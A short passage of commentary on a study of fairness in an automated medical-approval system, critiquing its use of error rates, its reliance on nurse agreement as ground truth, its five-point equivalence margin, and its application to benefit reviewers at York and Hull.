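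The researchers rejected equal approval rates as a test of fairness, because medical guidelines can legitimately lead to different approval rates for women and men or for younger and older patients. They compared error rates instead, using 7,166 cases and 27 guidelines. The error rate was 5.8% for women and 6.3% for men, and the gap remained small after they adjusted for the guideline in a regression. They had decided that differences within five percentage points were too small to matter. For race, they had only 920 cases and called the result inconclusive.

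The argument against approval rates is sound and applies equally to sites. But an "error" in this study means the system disagreed with the nurse who reviewed the case. The nurses' decisions are a weaker standard than blind re-review, and the paper does not state whether the nurses saw the system's recommendation first. If they did, the error rate is really an override rate, and careless approval by the nurses would make the system look more accurate.

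The five-point margin is also wide for errors this rare. One group could have a 6% error rate and another almost 11%, and the difference would still count as negligible. An agency comparing reviewers should set its margin according to the harm a mistake does. It should also report missed errors and false overrides separately, because a claimant who wrongly loses a benefit suffers more than one whose file takes an extra day.

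Error rates also depend on case mix, so Selvaraj and colleagues adjust for the guideline. Reviewers leave wrong decisions in 5.75% of claims at York and 8% at Hull. An auditor who switched from approval rates to error rates without adjusting for the kind of claim would blame Hull's reviewers for the tool's mistakes.
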